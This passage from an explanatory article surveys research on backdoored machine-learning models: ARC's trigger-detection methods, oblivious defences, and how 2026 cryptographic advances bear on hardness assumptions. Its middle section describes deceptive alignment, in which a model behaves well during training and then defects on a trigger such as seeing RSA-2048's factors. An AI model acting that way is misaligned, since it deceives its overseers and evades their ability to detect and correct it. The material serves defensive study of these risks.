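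A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated the available functions can be. For neural networks, *d* is similar to the number of parameters. The defender trains many new models on the suspect function's outputs for random inputs, then takes the majority vote of their outputs on the input in question. If the result differs from the suspect function's output, the defender reports a trigger.

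Suppose *d* is one million and the backdoor affects one input in a billion. If each new model is trained on about 200 million examples, it has at most a one-in-five chance of encountering an affected input. With 1,000 such models, the proof guarantees that the defender is wrong less than 2% of the time. The training method in the proof takes exponential time, so the result shows only that the information needed for detection is available. ARC hopes that faster approximations will work in practice.

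The same method might work on a model with the RSA-2048 rule. New models trained on its ordinary replies would never see the factors, so they would probably not learn the rule. If an input then contained the factors, only the original model would behave abnormally. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the method would work here, because the factors are not a randomly chosen trigger.

With realistic computing power, whether the defender can detect a trigger depends on the kind of function. Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient detection is possible whenever the functions are efficiently learnable from examples. They also prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, efficient detection is impossible for circuits in general. A circuit is a network of simple logical operations and can represent essentially anything a neural network can. In this worst case,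 a defender given the complete circuit and the trigger itself still can't do noticeably better than guessing.

Of these results, this one comes closest to showing that nobody can prevent a backdoor's effect, but it applies to a function that outputs only 0 or 1, and neither output looks wrong by itself. If a language model's trigger produces an obviously harmful reply, a monitor could block the reply without recognising the trigger.

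### A cheap test for decision trees

Learning a new model isn't always necessary. A decision tree answers a series of yes-or-no questions about its input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the result. If the input is random bits, each question is equally likely to send it left or right, so the chance of reaching a particular leaf at depth 40 is one in 2^40. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance of reaching any leaf at least that deep is below one in a billion.

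A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve a deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one. The original tree is unlikely to lead a random input to a deep leaf, so the defender can run the tree once and raise an alarm if the input ends up unusually deep. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because the defender checks how the tree reached its answer instead of comparing the answer with those of other models.

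The equivalent for neural networks would be to look for a mechanism that is active on the trigger but rarely on other inputs. This may be difficult. Thomas Read found a simple logical formula with a backdoor that affects only one input, even though random inputs regularly produce every possible combination of values at every step of the formula. A monitor that looked for unusual combinations at individual steps would miss the backdoor. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form makes the rare combination visible, so Christiano and colleagues suggest that such defences may have to simplify the function first.

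### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) describes another approach, in which the defender tries to get good answers from a model that may have a backdoor, without deciding whether it has one.

For example, suppose a model should multiply its input by 3, but an attacker has made it answer 0 for the input 7. Because the correct function is linear, the defender can ask for the answers to 17 and 10, which are 51 and 30, and subtract them to get 21, the correct answer for 7. A pair picked at random is unlikely to include 7, so the defender doesn't need to know that 7 is the trigger.

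According to Christiano and colleagues' summary of the results, this kind of correction is efficient for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial. For another class, called Fourier-heavy functions, the defender can efficiently produce a complete clean model. The corrected answers are accurate on average, but they aren't guaranteed to match the original model's answer on a given input.

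These methods rely on known mathematical relationships between a function's outputs for different inputs. A language model's outputs don't follow such simple rules, so no one can calculate its output for one prompt by subtracting its outputs for two others.

### Could ordinary training produce such a trigger?

The planted backdoors above all require an attacker, but Christiano and Hubinger were worried about models that develop a trigger for dangerous behaviour by themselves. One possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because it has worked out that it is being trained, then behaves differently once it sees convincing evidence that training is over. Hilton (2024), in a talk called *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, notes that common training methods improve average behaviour well but don't give good guarantees for the worst case.

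Hubinger argues that a deceptive model could choose a condition like seeing the factors of RSA-2048 because no adversary can fake it. A model that can reason about its situation and multiply large numbers could, in principle, adopt this rule itself, so training wouldn't have to build complicated cryptography into the weights. But the model would have to keep to this plan throughout training, and it would give up every opportunity to misbehave until someone published the factors. It might prefer an easier condition, such as convincing news from after its training.

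There are good reasons to doubt that training would produce the more elaborate constructions. ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as its own example. Bogdanov and colleagues observe that nearly all cryptography relies on rigid arithmetic, where a small change can destroy security, and that such arithmetic is hard to express in a system that learns from noisy data. Triggers in fine-tuned language models seem consistent with these doubts, since a fragment of the trigger or a related word often works too.

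Hard-to-find inputs can arise even without an attacker. The 2026 theorem implies that honest networks of the kind it covers already contain pairs of inputs that no efficient search can find. Bogdanov and colleagues find this remarkable in such an ordinary building block of machine learning. But these pairs show only that the network fails to distinguish two inputs, not that it has a hidden plan or would do anything harmful.

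ARC points out that people already struggle to understand most neural networks, so training could also hide a trigger without formal obfuscation, imperfectly but well enough in practice. Here the developer has an advantage over the defender in the game, because the developer can examine the whole training process. In ARC's worst-case construction, anyone with the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger, and a training record might similarly contain the information needed to find a trigger learned in training.

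Retraining is less promising against deceptive alignment than against a planted backdoor. If ordinary training produced a deceptive model once, a new model might become deceptive for the same reasons and respond to the same evidence. ARC therefore expects its voting method to transfer poorly, and is more hopeful about mechanistic defences that could recognise how a model concludes that it is no longer in training.

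### The assumptions in December 2026

In September 2026, AI systems raised the record for the largest publicly factored RSA challenge number from 829 bits to 862 and then to 896, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The AI agents adapted existing software to run on graphics processors and used idle machines. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the second record, said that many organisations with large numbers of these processors could now break 1024-bit keys.

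RSA-2048 is still far beyond these records. By the usual estimate for the best known method on ordinary computers, factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit number, and factoring a 2048-bit number takes roughly 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit one. A better algorithm or a large quantum computer could change this and make the model in Christiano's example testable.

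The white-box results rely on the hardness of lattice problems rather than factoring. The Random Fourier Features backdoor relies on it to stay hidden, and the 2026 backdoor relies on it only to keep others from using the backdoor. Researchers have studied lattice problems intensively while looking for encryption that can withstand quantum computers. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not broken any standardised cryptographic method and that nobody expected them to. They added that breaking assumptions like theirs would have sweeping consequences for all of modern computing.

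Later that month, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, developed the attack in 60 hours, with about $100,000 in usage costs. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, so breaking a key with 128-bit security would take about 2^64 steps instead of 2^128. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack.

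The attack on HAWK weakens the argument that a cryptographic assumption is safe because experts have failed for a few years to break it. HAWK wasn't yet a standard, and its security rests on a different lattice problem from Learning With Errors, so the attack doesn't refute the assumptions behind the backdoor results.

In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each on three variables. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the computer-checked proof that slower growth is possible.

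A subexponential algorithm for solving formulas wouldn't by itself make hashes easy to invert. A formula for inverting SHA-256 has tens of thousands of variables, because it has to represent every intermediate step. If *n* is the number of variables and *n* = 50,000, an algorithm that takes 2^(*n*/log₂ *n*) steps would need about 2^3,200, far more than the 2^256 tries needed for guessing. Even an algorithm that takes 2^√*n* steps would need about 2^224, which is still infeasible. The backdoor theorems also assume only that no polynomial-time method exists, and a subexponential algorithm can be slower than polynomial without contradicting that assumption.

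A practical proof that P equals NP would be far more serious. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The question was still open in early December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding "VP versus VNP" conjecture* (2026). Fortnow and his fellow complexity theorist Scott Aaronson both believe that P and NP are different. If P equals NP, one-way functions don't exist, and neither do secure digital signatures. Proving that P and NP are different wouldn't guarantee secure cryptography, because cryptography needs problems that are hard in typical cases as well as in the worst case.

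Of the results that rely on hardness, the black-box result makes the weakest assumption. Bogdanov and colleagues note that it needs only that one-way functions exist, so it could hold even if RSA and lattice-based cryptography were both broken, as long as some other one-way function, perhaps a hash, remained secure. Their own guarantee that testers can't distinguish honest models from backdoored ones doesn't even need one-way functions. If P equalled NP, testers might find the hidden inputs efficiently, but they still couldn't tell whether anyone had planted them.
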